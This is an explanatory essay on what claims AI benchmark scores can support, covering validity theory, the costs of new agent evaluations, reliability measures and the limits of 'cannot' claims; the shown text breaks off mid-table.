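# What Claims Existing AI Benchmarks Can Support

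## Scores, claims and validity

An artificial intelligence (AI) benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI systems. An item is one question or task, such as a multiple-choice chemistry question or a software bug to fix. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a system, and lawmakers have started to rely on them too. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues note in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) that the European Union's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models carry systemic risk.

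Most people want a benchmark score to support a claim about the system that goes beyond the test items, such as that it reasons well or that a hospital could trust its advice. Validity concerns whether the score supports that claim. The term comes from psychological and educational testing, where specialists have disagreed about its meaning for a century. *Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016) gives the definition that the main American professional bodies in the field now agree on: validity is how well evidence and theory back up what someone takes the scores to mean when using them for a particular purpose.

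### How a benchmark produces a score

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) lists four parts of a classic benchmark: a problem to solve, a dataset split into training and evaluation portions, a metric that turns answers into numbers, and a public leaderboard that ranks the systems. Its example is MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits that the system has to identify. Current methods get about 99.87% of the images right, so the test no longer distinguishes between good systems. A model need not be trained on a benchmark's own data, and general-purpose language models are usually given only the evaluation portion.

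Each item pairs an input with a reference answer. The scorer compares the system's answer with the reference, assigns an error, and averages the errors over all the items:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the system, xᵢ an item, yᵢ its reference answer, n the number of items, and ℓ the rule that assigns the error. If ℓ gives 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, R̂ is the share of wrong answers and accuracy is 1 − R̂. A system that solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school pupils, has an error of 0.25 and an accuracy of 75%.

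Someone who reports the 75% score usually means at least that the system would do about as well on further problems of the same kind. This treats R̂ as an estimate of the expected error, which is the average error over the whole population the items came from. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify the estimate: the items are independent of the system, so that it has not trained on them; they are independent random draws from one population; and there are enough of them. Twenty items only weakly meet the last condition, since 15 right answers are compatible with a true success rate between roughly 53% and 89% (a 95% interval). More problems would narrow this range, but the evaluator would still need other kinds of arguments to support claims about anything besides olympiad problems.

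### Measurement, evaluation and claim

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) uses the olympiad case to distinguish measurements, evaluations and claims, which people often confuse. A measurement assigns a value to some property of a system, such as the fact that it solved 15 of 20 problems. An evaluation interprets the measurement in context, for example as showing that the system is proficient in competition-level algebra. A claim asserts something about the system based on the evaluation, for example that it reasons like a human expert.

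Each step claims more than the number of solved problems shows. The olympiad also includes geometry, number theory and combinatorics, so the claim about algebra depends on which 15 problems the system solved. The step to expert reasoning is much larger. Salaudeen and colleagues observe that human reasoning includes common sense, adaptability and monitoring one's own thinking, and olympiad results give little information about these.

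They also consider a more modest claim, that the system can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook as well. They find this reasonable because olympiad problems often call for undergraduate techniques. That reason is doubtful, since the contest is for pupils who have not yet been to university. Still, anyone who doubts the claim can test it directly by giving the system the textbook questions and counting the correct answers.

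Accuracy on the textbook questions is a criterion, something that an evaluator can measure directly. Mathematical reasoning is a construct, an abstract property that an evaluator can measure only through indicators. Claims about constructs need different evidence from claims about criteria. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the example of a test, X, that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them that they have failed an examination. If the claim is only that X predicts sweating, the coefficient and a description of the study are sufficient, because the claim doesn't interpret what X measures. A claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs other kinds of evidence, because X might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students might sweat when they fail. The further evidence has to distinguish between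 these two interpretations.

The evidence needed to interpret an olympiad score also depends on the claim being made. Using the score to predict accuracy on textbook problems requires evidence that the two are correlated. To treat it as a sign of reasoning, we need to show that reasoning explains the score better than alternatives do, such as the system having been trained on many published olympiad solutions.

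### Five forms of validity

Cronbach and Meehl distinguished predictive, concurrent, content and construct validity. Predictive and concurrent validity are now commonly grouped as criterion validity, because both involve comparing a test with a criterion and differ mainly in whether the criterion is measured later or at about the same time. Salaudeen and colleagues add external and consequential validity and treat all five forms as separate, whereas an influential school in testing treats every kind of validity as an aspect of construct validity. The table lists the question each form raises for someone who wants to use the olympiad score to support a claim about reasoning.

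| Form | What it means | The question for the olympiad score |
|---|---|---|
| Content validity | The items cover what the claim is about | Do olympiad problems take in enough of what belongs to reasoning? |
| Criterion validity | The score predicts, or agrees with, an outcome that one can measure directly | Does olympiad accuracy predict other results, such as scores on tests of common sense? |
| Construct validity | The score reflects the abstract property in the claim | Does success depend on all the components of reasoning, and on nothing else? |
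| External validity | The result holds in settings other than the one tested | Does the success carry over to textbook linear algebra in a different format? |
| Consequential validity | Using the score for its purpose has acceptable effects | Does the pursuit of olympiad scores lead developers to neglect other reasoning skills? |

How much each form of validity matters depends on the claim. Cronbach and Meehl remark that an employer need not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, so long as the block test predicts something the employer does care about. Criterion validity matters most in that case. If the claim is only about accuracy on olympiad problems, the score already measures that accuracy, and the remaining questions are whether the 20 problems are a fair selection and whether the result would hold under other conditions.

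### Valid for which inference?

All five questions in the table concern a step from a score to a claim. Validity therefore applies to each of these steps rather than to the benchmark itself. Cronbach and Meehl called it naive to ask whether a psychological test is valid, writing that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The same test can lead to both good and bad inferences, so no single verdict on the test would fit them all.

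In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), the educational measurement theorist Michael Kane argues that whoever proposes an interpretation or use of a score should write out the inferences and assumptions that lead from the test responses to the conclusion, then ask how plausible each one is. More ambitious claims need more support, but people keep making them because they tend to be more useful. Kane also separates interpreting a score from using it. Good evidence that a score reflects mathematical skill is not enough to justify using it to choose a school's tutoring software, and if the choice turns out badly, the score may still reflect mathematical skill.

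Scores on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that was for years the main test of image classification, support some claims better than others, so the benchmark can't be called simply valid or invalid. Freiesleben and Zezulka review a study in which researchers rebuilt the test by following the original method of collecting pictures. Systems did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking hardly changed. Other image collections gave the same pattern. An ImageNet score is therefore poor evidence of how often a system will err on other photographs, but fairly good evidence that it will beat a lower-scoring system on them.

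Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, treat validity as a property of the instrument rather than of inferences. They define a test as valid for measuring an attribute when the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer meets this definition because heat makes the mercury expand, regardless of what people believe about thermometers or want to do with the reading. This view is attractive because it separates whether a test is valid from the evidence that it is. Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *Valid for What?*, compares this to the difference between a true belief and a justified one, and uses "validation" only for the process of justifying the claim that a test is valid.

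The causal definition of validity is demanding when applied to the olympiad. Mathematical reasoning would have to exist as a property of AI systems, and systems with more of it would have to score higher because they have more of it. If the 20 problems were in a system's training data, its score would have some other cause. The causal definition identifies this problem more directly than a correlation could.

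The causal definition of validity proposed by Borsboom and colleagues has difficulties too. Larroulet Philippi asks how tight the causal link between attribute and score must be. If every difference in the attribute, and nothing else, must change the score, then no real test is valid, because a finite list of questions cannot register every small difference, and mood and motivation also affect results. Requiring only that some differences in the attribute cause some differences in the score is far too permissive, because a measure of any remote effect of intelligence would then count as a measure of intelligence. Larroulet Philippi argues that no standard in between works either, unless one says what the measurement is for. If that is right, the definition must refer to purpose, which Borsboom and colleagues had tried to exclude.

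The causal and inferential accounts of validity may be less opposed than they look. Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, argues that the causal account explains what it is for a test to measure something, while the psychologist Samuel Messick's version of the inferential account supplies the methods for finding out whether it does. Freiesleben and Zezulka apply this division to benchmarks. It seems right for claims about a construct. An evaluator making such a claim has to argue, among other things, that the construct and not something else produced the scores, so the causal claim is one of the assumptions on Kane's list. A claim about a criterion can often do without that assumption. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that if olympiad accuracy reliably predicted textbook accuracy, it could be valid for that use even while people disagreed about what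 it measures.

The division of labour does not settle whether the consequences of testing bear on validity. Borsboom and colleagues deny that its social effects do, while Kane holds that bad effects can make a use of scores unacceptable. They may partly be disagreeing about what the word "validity" should cover. Under either definition, somebody has to judge whether the effects of using a score are acceptable before acting on it.

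### From single tasks to general-purpose models

Early AI benchmarks were deliberately used to support only narrow claims. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that in 1966 the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert set a group of students to build a significant part of a visual system over one summer. Such promises went unmet, funding fell, and officials at DARPA, the American defence research agency that had paid for much of the work, had no way to tell whether anyone was making progress. In the 1980s they responded with the Common Task Framework. Competitors received the same public training data for one concrete problem, and a referee scored their systems on data held back from them. The early problems were practical, such as speech recognition and machine translation. A speech recognition score on held-back recordings supported a claim about how well a system transcribed similar recordings,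 and few people used it to claim more.

Salaudeen and colleagues describe how claims about AI systems moved further from what the tests measured as the systems changed. At first, the test data came from the same source as the training data. Later, developers trained a model on a large collection such as ImageNet, adapted it to other tasks, and took success on those tasks as a sign that the initial training had taught it something generally useful. The models that followed could handle many tasks without adaptation. Because no single task defines what such a model is for, people began to describe it by abstract abilities such as reasoning and intelligence, and to cite narrow tests as proof.

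*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) was an early objection to "general" benchmarks. Its title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world, and the paper argues that calling a benchmark "general" makes a similar promise. Much of its evidence concerns how benchmark contents were chosen. The makers of GLUE, a widely used test of "general language understanding", collected 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues and chose among them largely on practical grounds such as licensing and file format. The final tasks were all in English, and all asked the system to classify single sentences or pairs of sentences. ImageNet was skewed geographically, with 45% of its pictures in one analysis coming from the United States and about 1% each from China and India.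 Benchmark scores were still used to support broad claims. In January 2021, for example, Microsoft described a model's better-than-human score on SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, as a milestone on the way to general AI.

This criticism of content validity is hard to answer, because a handful of convenient tasks cannot represent language understanding as a whole. Raji and colleagues also argue that no dataset could capture general ability, however many tasks it included. That conclusion is less secure, since a test can be informative about things it does not contain, as the stability of the ImageNet rankings suggests. They still consider benchmarks useful, but recommend using them only for concrete, well-defined tasks.

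Criticism of benchmarks has since grown. Eriksson and colleagues gathered about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that are mainly about problems with benchmarks, and more than half date from 2023 or later. According to Salaudeen and colleagues, much of the work on validity sets out the conditions for a good measurement of a well-defined concept. This is more helpful to someone designing a new test than to someone checking whether a published score supports a claim. Salaudeen and colleagues' own approach allows the evaluator to start from the score. Olympiad accuracy, for example, may be an inadequate measure of reasoning and still support a narrower claim. Nobody can build a new evaluation for every claim people make about AI systems, so evaluators need to work out what they can conclude from the imperfect tests that already exist.

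## What new evaluations cost and what reuse saves

A bespoke evaluation is a new evaluation designed to test one particular claim. People stretch old scores to fit new claims mainly because bespoke evaluations are expensive. Their costs come from writing the items, checking them, running the systems, grading the answers, and repeating the runs to see how much the results vary by chance.

Recent costs for three benchmarks are split very differently among these parts. All three test AI agents, which work through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. PaperBench has an agent reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) calculates what that costs. *SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has coding agents find and repair security flaws in small software projects. *DRBench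 Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) has agents write research reports and checks how many of 44,102 listed points the reports cover.

| Cost | PaperBench | SecProbe | DRBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the items | No figure | About $226 for 353 tasks | $1,611 for 144 questions and their grading criteria |
| Checking them | No figure | Experts' time, not priced | Annotators' time, not priced |
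| Running the systems once | About $8,000 for one agent | About $5,000 for nine models, each in two set-ups | $1,069 for 16 agents |
| Grading the answers | About $1,320 | Automated tests, not priced separately | $629 |
| Running and grading eight times | About $75,000 | About $40,000 | About $13,600 |

The last row multiplies the single-run costs by eight. Repetition matters most for claims about reliability. Hugging Face cites a result from TAU-bench, a test of customer-service agents, in which success fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed in all eight runs. An evaluator who only wants to know whether an agent can do a task at all may need fewer runs.

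Grading can cost more than producing the work being graded. DRBench Pro's automated grader cost about 27 cents a report, while the cheapest agent wrote a report for just over one cent. The cost also depends on which model does the grading. Grading one PaperBench attempt costs $66 with OpenAI's o3-mini and about $830 with OpenAI's o1.

Huang and colleagues don't report what it cost to check whether DRBench Pro's grader could be trusted, but it was probably a large expense. Annotators with doctoral-level training labelled 3,695 of the grader's decisions, and two people labelled each one independently. If each label took one minute and an annotator cost $50 an hour, the labelling alone would cost about $6,200, nearly four times what Huang and colleagues paid in model fees to build the benchmark. These rates are invented, but they would have to be very low for the checking to cost less than the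 model fees.

### What it costs to run an agent

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project that tests agents on existing benchmarks under common conditions, offers one of the fullest public accounts of running costs. According to Hugging Face, HAL spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. Each run, meaning one attempt by one agent at one task, cost about $1.84 on average. Running everything eight times would cost about $320,000. These figures exclude the cost of writing benchmark items, since HAL reused existing ones.

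Costs vary widely around the average. Running one agent once through TAU-bench's airline tasks cost between $0.31 and $180. For GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, the range was $7.80 to $2,829. Much of this variation comes from what developers charge for their models. Claude Opus 4.1 cost 150 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash for the same amount of input text.

The scaffold, the software around the model that manages its tools, memory and repeated attempts, also affects the price. Hugging Face reports that a separate $22,000 study found a 33-fold difference in cost on identical tasks, which Hugging Face attributes to the choice of scaffold. Spending more does not reliably improve results. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, one agent cost $1,577 and got 40% of the tasks right, while another cost $171 and got 42%. The agents used different models as well as different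 scaffolds, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

A claim about a model costs more to test than a claim about one product built on it, because the evaluator should try the model in several scaffolds and pay for a full evaluation in each. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, notes that even HAL used at most two scaffolds per benchmark and ran each combination once.

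Many of the models behind these figures are more than a year old, and prices have been changing quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) combined the prices providers charged between April 2024 and November 2025 with records of how much text each model processed on three benchmarks. It found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Over the same period, the price of running the most capable models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because newer models were larger and produced much more text while reasoning.

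The relevant trend depends on the claim. Testing whether a system about as capable as last year's can handle a task costs far less than it did a year ago. But most claims that attract attention concern the newest systems, and testing those has become more expensive if the trend has continued. There is less evidence for software engineering, where Gundlach and colleagues had 21 prices, than for science questions, where they had 138.

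### How many benchmarks there are to reuse

A total count of AI benchmarks would depend on what counts as a separate benchmark, since HELM, a single collection from 2022, contained 42 test scenarios. Counts within one field are easier to interpret. Huang and colleagues compare DRBench Pro with nine other benchmarks for agents that write research reports, and date most of them to 2026. Luo and colleagues list five other benchmarks and frameworks for testing agents on software security, each with between 40 and 1,507 tasks.

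New systems also arrive quickly. Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line work, had results for 50 agents when it opened in October 2025 and for 101 about three and a half months later. An evaluator with a new claim will therefore often find a benchmark on a related subject, and sometimes results for the system in question.

Published results can save the whole cost of running the systems. Ndzomga's study drew on HAL runs that had cost about $46,000 by then, and it needed no new runs because HAL publishes each agent's result on each task. Ndzomga observes that most benchmarks don't publish such item-level data. Hugging Face notes that when earlier evaluators report only a total score, an AI company, a university group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same models on the same tasks.

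Hugging Face also claims that using each expensive result twice would save more than every method of shortening benchmarks combined. That seems too strong for agent benchmarks, because using a result twice halves the cost per use, and Ndzomga's shortening method alone saves about as much. The claim is more plausible for benchmarks in which each item requires training a new model, since Hugging Face found no general way to shorten those.

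### Running fewer items

Item selection lowers the cost of running a benchmark by leaving out items that reveal little about the differences between systems. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Efficiency*, a textbook chapter, explains the idea through item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing. The simplest version gives each system an ability θ and each item a difficulty β. The probability P that the system gets the item right, and the information I that its answer provides about θ, are:

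P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

I = P(1 − P)

The information, I, is greatest when P is 0.5, where it equals 0.25. If a system has a 99% chance of success on an item, I is only about 0.01, so it would take about 25 such items to learn as much as from one item with P at 0.5. An adaptive test repeatedly gives the system the most informative item available and updates the estimate of its ability, stopping when the estimate is precise enough. The evaluator has to know the items' difficulties in advance, so a pilot group of systems must be run on them first.

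Savings on question-and-answer benchmarks can be very large. Hugging Face reports that researchers cut MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, from 14,000 questions to 100 and still estimated scores with an error of about 2%. Other researchers reduced the computation for HELM by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking of models.

Agent benchmarks are harder to shorten because they have fewer tasks and because a new scaffold can change which tasks are difficult for an agent. Ndzomga tested a simple rule on eight of them, keeping only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of past attempts had solved. Even at the edges of that band, a task provides 84% of the maximum information. The rule did not suit SciCode, which had only four tasks in the band. On the other seven benchmarks, it removed between 44% and 70% of the tasks. For the six with cost data, the typical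 cost of evaluating one agent would fall by about $447, from roughly $720.

To measure how much accuracy the shortened benchmarks lose, Ndzomga compared several selection rules and used the shortened benchmarks to predict results for agents that had not been used to choose the tasks. With the best rule for each benchmark, the average rank correlation between the predicted rankings and those from the full benchmark was between 0.90 and 0.96 across five kinds of test, where 1 would mean an identical order. In the least favourable case, the shortened benchmarks ordered about 90% of pairs of agents correctly.

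Predicted scores were much less reliable. Ndzomga measured their accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than assigning every agent the average score. R² fell from 0.90 in the easiest test to 0.65 when the agents used an unfamiliar scaffold, and to 0.54 when the test set was a random fifth of the agents. On Online Mind2Web, R² dropped below zero for unfamiliar scaffolds, while the rank correlation stayed above 0.90. Ndzomga therefore advises against using the method to make claims about how capable an agent is in absolute terms.

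Ndzomga also argues that rankings are safer to use than scores, even from a full benchmark, because a distortion that stretches or shifts every score in the same way leaves the order unchanged. This is right for such distortions, but a scaffold that suits one model better than another can still reverse their order, and so can test items that appeared in only one model's training data.

A shortened benchmark can't support a wider claim than the full one, because at best it reproduces the full benchmark's result. If a high score on a set of coding tasks is weak evidence that an agent could maintain a hospital's software, an accurate estimate of that score from fewer tasks is equally weak evidence. The shortened version usually supports less. For example, the 30–70% rule drops the hardest tasks, so its results give little evidence about whether an agent can do them.

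Item selection also depends on reuse. Ndzomga estimates that five to ten agents must complete the whole benchmark before the selection rule is usable, and about 15 before it is stable. A bespoke evaluation has no such results when the first system takes it, so item selection saves nothing if the evaluation serves only one claim about one system.

### Tests written by models

Reusing a benchmark is hardest to justify when a model can cheaply write a good test for the exact claim. In SecProbe, the evaluator chooses a type of security flaw, a kind of software and a level of difficulty. Five AI agents then research the flaw, plan the task, design attacks to test any repair, build the software and review the result. A fixed program checks, among other things, that the software works, that it still has the flaws, and that a reference repair passes every test. Tasks that fail go back for correction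 up to ten times.

Luo and colleagues estimate the model fees for writing each task at $0.64. Their 353 tasks cover 151 types of flaw, compared with 88 for the broadest of the earlier benchmarks they list. A bank might want to know whether a coding agent can repair access-control flaws in Java software like its own. At SecProbe's average rates, 50 tailored tasks would cost $32 to write and about $39 to run once with one agent. The total of about $71 is low enough that the bank would not need to guess from a general coding score to save money.

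This objection to relying on old benchmarks is serious, but its strength depends on how good the generated tests are. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had language models write questions in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's thoughts. They then filtered out questions that were ambiguous, had wrong reference answers or didn't follow the instructions, which left 14,893 of 16,669. The share rejected ranged from 3.5% to 14.1% across the six main models.

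Two people also audited a sample of 146 questions, and at least one of them found a fatal flaw in 5. That rate is encouraging, but the reported level of agreement implies that only one of the five was flagged by both raters. If trained readers disagree about which questions are broken, a small audit can't establish that a generated test is sound.

How well a model answered questions only weakly predicted how well it wrote them, with a correlation of about 0.37, so an evaluator can't just pick the highest-scoring model to write the questions. When more of a model's questions were rejected, the remaining ones also tended to be worse at separating strong systems from weak ones. This pattern is based on six models, most of them small or now dated, and current models may do better.

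A solution can pass an automated test without fully completing the task. In SecProbe, a security expert examined 100 repairs that had passed every test and judged eight incomplete. Experts also reviewed a selection of the tasks and accepted 92% of them. Both results are good for material that cost so little, but obtaining them required experts.

The model that writes a test can influence which systems do well on it. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the questions and grading criteria for DRBench Pro, and a newer Claude model came first. Huang and colleagues had a model from another company, Kimi K2.6, build a second version for ten cases and ran four systems on it. The newer Claude model still came first, but its lead over the next system shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. Its score fell from 57% to 40%, and the other three fell by 12 to 18 points. The size of the change is uncertain with only ten cases.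 The order of the average scores stayed the same, but any claim that an agent covers a certain percentage of what matters would have depended heavily on which model wrote the test.

The published cost of DRBench Pro, $1,611, also covers only the 48 topics that Huang and colleagues kept of the 240 they mapped. If the other maps cost the same per topic, the maps alone came to about $6,500.

Generated tests also depend on older material. For each set, Zheng and colleagues took an existing benchmark and extracted the topics and terms that the models had to cover, and DRBench Pro takes its topics and facts from Wikipedia. An evaluator can choose sources that fit the claim, which is an advantage over using a ready-made benchmark, but must still show that the items cover the claim and that success on them carries over to real work. Luo and colleagues warn that success on SecProbe's artificial projects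 does not guarantee secure software in use.

### How far the cost has fallen

A custom evaluation to test a single claim about a single agent is now affordable in fields like software security, where a program can check most of the answers. In the bank example, the model fees would be a minor expense for the bank.

When many claims are tested on many systems, running the tests costs far more than writing them. Writing a hundred tests of SecProbe's size, one for each claim, would cost about $22,600. Running one agent once on all of them would add about $28,000. Running all 18 of SecProbe's combinations of model and scaffold would cost $500,000, and eight repeats would bring that to $4 million, of which writing would be less than 1%. Adaptive selection helps only modestly. On agents not used to calibrate the tasks, SecProbe needed 140 adaptively selected tasks to reach a set precision, compared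 with 181 chosen at random.

Writing an evaluation can be a large share of its cost. In DRBench Pro, it made up almost half the recorded bill, because an expensive model did the writing and many of the tested agents were cheap to run. But an evaluator pays for writing only once, while running and grading add to the bill for every new system.

Cheap models have reduced the cost of checking less than any other cost of a new evaluation. Automated checks can replace experts only to the extent that people trust them, and that trust comes from comparing them with experts' judgements, as SecProbe and DRBench Pro both did. Old benchmarks need expert checking too, but several evaluators can share the results of one audit, whereas every bespoke test needs its own.

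## Stating the claim and working out what evidence it needs

Reusing an old benchmark saves money only if its results bear on the claim someone wants to make. To check this, the evaluator needs to state the claim in a form that evidence could contradict. "AI can do graduate-level science" is too vague. It names no system, and its defenders could answer any failure by saying that another model would have passed or that the questions were unfair.

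A testable version, with an invented model and figures, might be "As of June, the March release of Model M, with reasoning mode on and no web access, correctly answers at least 80% of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry on the first attempt." This specifies the system, tasks, conditions, level of performance and period, so anyone who doubts the claim knows what to run and what result would refute it.

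### The details that claims leave out

Published research often omits these details. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that test language models in medicine, law, coding, education and other fields. It estimates that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general instead of the specific models tested. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text it could analyse gave the date of the tests. Many recent models can answer at once or reason at length first, and 21.2% of the full texts on such models stated which mode the researchers used. A language model did most of the labelling for the audit, so some judgements may be wrong, but a direct count in a checked sample of 231 papers gave almost the same share of general conclusions.

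Gringras and Salahshoor describe an imaginary study to show the harm. It tests GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, without reasoning, tools or web search, and its abstract concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". A doctor who reads the abstract or the headline can't tell that the result concerns one cheap model in one set-up.

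The date matters because researchers often test models that are already behind the best available. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate the median gap at 10.45 points on an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. That estimate assumes that undated tests took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. People also read a paper months or years after the tests, when the gap has grown further.

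The conditions can change a score as much as the choice of model does. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. When they rewrote the instructions to state explicitly what the scoring program would check, the average success rate of an agent built on GPT-5 rose from 57.6% to 68.1%. Both scores are correct, but the lower one supports a claim about how the agent handles ordinary, sometimes vague requests. An employer whose staff write such requests should use the lower score.

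Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues argue in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems’ Capabilities* that evaluators should define the context and the metric as explicitly as the concept they want to measure. Evaluators should also define the required level of performance, because "accurately" could mean 60% or 99%, and an evaluator who sees a score of 76% may be tempted to decide that 75% was enough. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) therefore recommends setting the minimum acceptable results before running the evaluation.

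### "Better than" and "reaches this level"

The claim that M answers at least 80% of the questions correctly needs different evidence from the claim that M answers more of them correctly than N. A comparison can remain true even when a claim about the level of accuracy fails, as with the rebuilt ImageNet. But a comparison doesn't show that the better system is good enough, and a hospital choosing between two diagnostic tools may need to reject both.

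Claims that compare models are sometimes harder to support than claims about how well the models perform. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 contest in which 160 teams tried to predict how teenagers' lives would turn out from survey data. The results clearly showed that every model did poorly, but they didn't reliably identify the best one. When researchers repeatedly resampled the test data, the original winner at predicting school grades lost first place in more than half of the samples. The differences between models were too small for the ranking to mean much.

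Rankings also depend on the choice of benchmarks, as *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. A claim that M is better than N should therefore name the tasks, because "M is the better model" implies an advantage even on tasks where the two may never have been compared.

### "Can" and "does reliably"

"The agent can do this task" may mean that it has succeeded at least once or that it succeeds every time. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran the GPT-5 agent ten times on each OSWorld task. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once, but only about 36% on all ten runs.

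The agent's average success rate of 57.6% doesn't show this difference. If the agent had a 57.6% chance on every task in every run, independently of the other runs, then in ten runs it would solve nearly every task at least once but only about 0.4% of them every time. The real results must therefore come from a mixture of tasks that it solves almost always, almost never, and somewhere in between. An evaluator can see that mixture only in item-level data from repeated runs.

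A common measure of reliability is pass^k, the estimated probability that k runs of the same task all succeed:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of runs of each task, c is the number that succeeded, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A task that the agent solved in 8 of 10 runs contributes 56/120 to pass^3, which is an estimated 47% chance of three successes in three runs.

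*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) uses an invented example to show how one average can describe two different agents. Each attempts ten tasks four times and succeeds in 24 of 40 runs, or 60%. One agent solves six tasks every time and never solves the other four. The other agent solves nine tasks at least once but none all four times. A company could give the first agent the six tasks it always solves, but could not leave the second agent unsupervised on any task, even though that agent can solve more of them.

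Reliability also depends on the conditions an agent works in. *Claw-Eval* (2026) made agents' tools fail at random. As the failure rate rose from zero to 60%, the share of tasks that agents solved at least once in three attempts stayed nearly the same, but the share they solved all three times fell sharply. A score from a test with perfectly working tools may therefore support the claim that an agent can do a task, but still be poor evidence that it will do the task dependably in an office where software sometimes breaks. More capable models also aren't necessarily much more reliable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) compared 15 models on two benchmarks and found that 24 months of rapid gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

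Which sense of "can" matters depends on the use. One success in many attempts matters for breaking into a computer network, because an attacker can keep trying, but payroll software has to work every month. Getting a multiple-choice question right at least once shows almost nothing, because a system that guesses among four options has a 94% chance of doing so in ten attempts.

### Why a low score is weak evidence of inability

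A single genuine success shows that a system can do a task under some conditions, but a failure shows only that it did not do the task under the conditions of the test. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition that explains this asymmetry: a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Because the definition requires reliability, a single success is not enough to establish a capability in this sense. Under the same definition, a failure is no evidence against the capability if something prevented the system from making a proper attempt.

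Many things can prevent an agent from completing a task. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) lists refusals, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, and infrastructure failures. Unclear instructions can also cause failures. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues allowed agents up to five retries on OSWorld, with a simulated user who explained what was wrong with each failed attempt. The success rate of an agent built on the model Kimi 2.5 rose from 50.8% to 72.7%. This shows that many of the original failures were not due to a complete lack of the necessary skills. However, the higher figure doesn't measure what the agent would achieve alone, because the simulated user had access to the scoring signals.

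Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how such handicaps could add up on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. They start from a published score of 80.8% and estimate that nine successive downgrades, including an older model, no reasoning and fewer tools, would bring it down to 9.9%. The size of the drop is uncertain because six of the nine steps are interpolations from other comparisons, and the three they could measure directly also involve a change of model. But a study that reported only the 9.9% would give readers a poor idea of what AI could do.

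Chance adds to the difficulty. If a system fails in all of 30 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be almost 10% (the upper end of a 95% interval). At that rate, someone with ten attempts would succeed at least once about 65% of the time. These figures apply only to the set-up the evaluator tried, and a different prompt might work much better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives this dependence on prompts and examples as a reason it is hard to show with high confidence that a system cannot do something dangerous.

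An evaluator who wants to support a "cannot" claim should therefore give the system a fair chance: clear instructions, working tools, the best available reasoning mode, a generous budget and many attempts. Someone should also check the records for refusals and technical faults. Even then, the result supports only a claim such as "skilled testers could not get M to do this in June with these tools". Some kinds of help also change which claim the result can support. If a person solves a website's puzzle for the agent, the agent's later success isn't evidence that it can act alone. A refusal counts as a failure if the claim is about what a product does for its customers, but not if it is about what the underlying model could do for someone who removed its safeguards.

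### Four routes from a score to a claim

Once the claim is specific, an evaluator can use Salaudeen and colleagues' procedure to work out what evidence it needs. The evaluator first decides whether the claim is about a criterion, such as accuracy on a given exam, or a construct, such as reasoning. If it is about a criterion, the evaluator then checks whether the benchmark measured that criterion itself. If the benchmark measured something else, the evaluator has to decide whether the score can predict the criterion directly or whether the argument depends on a construct that links the two.

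The answers lead to four routes. The examples in the table all start from a score on GPQA, a benchmark of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

| Route | Example of a claim | Decisive forms of validity |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark measures the criterion itself | The system will do as well on new multiple-choice questions of this kind | Content and external |
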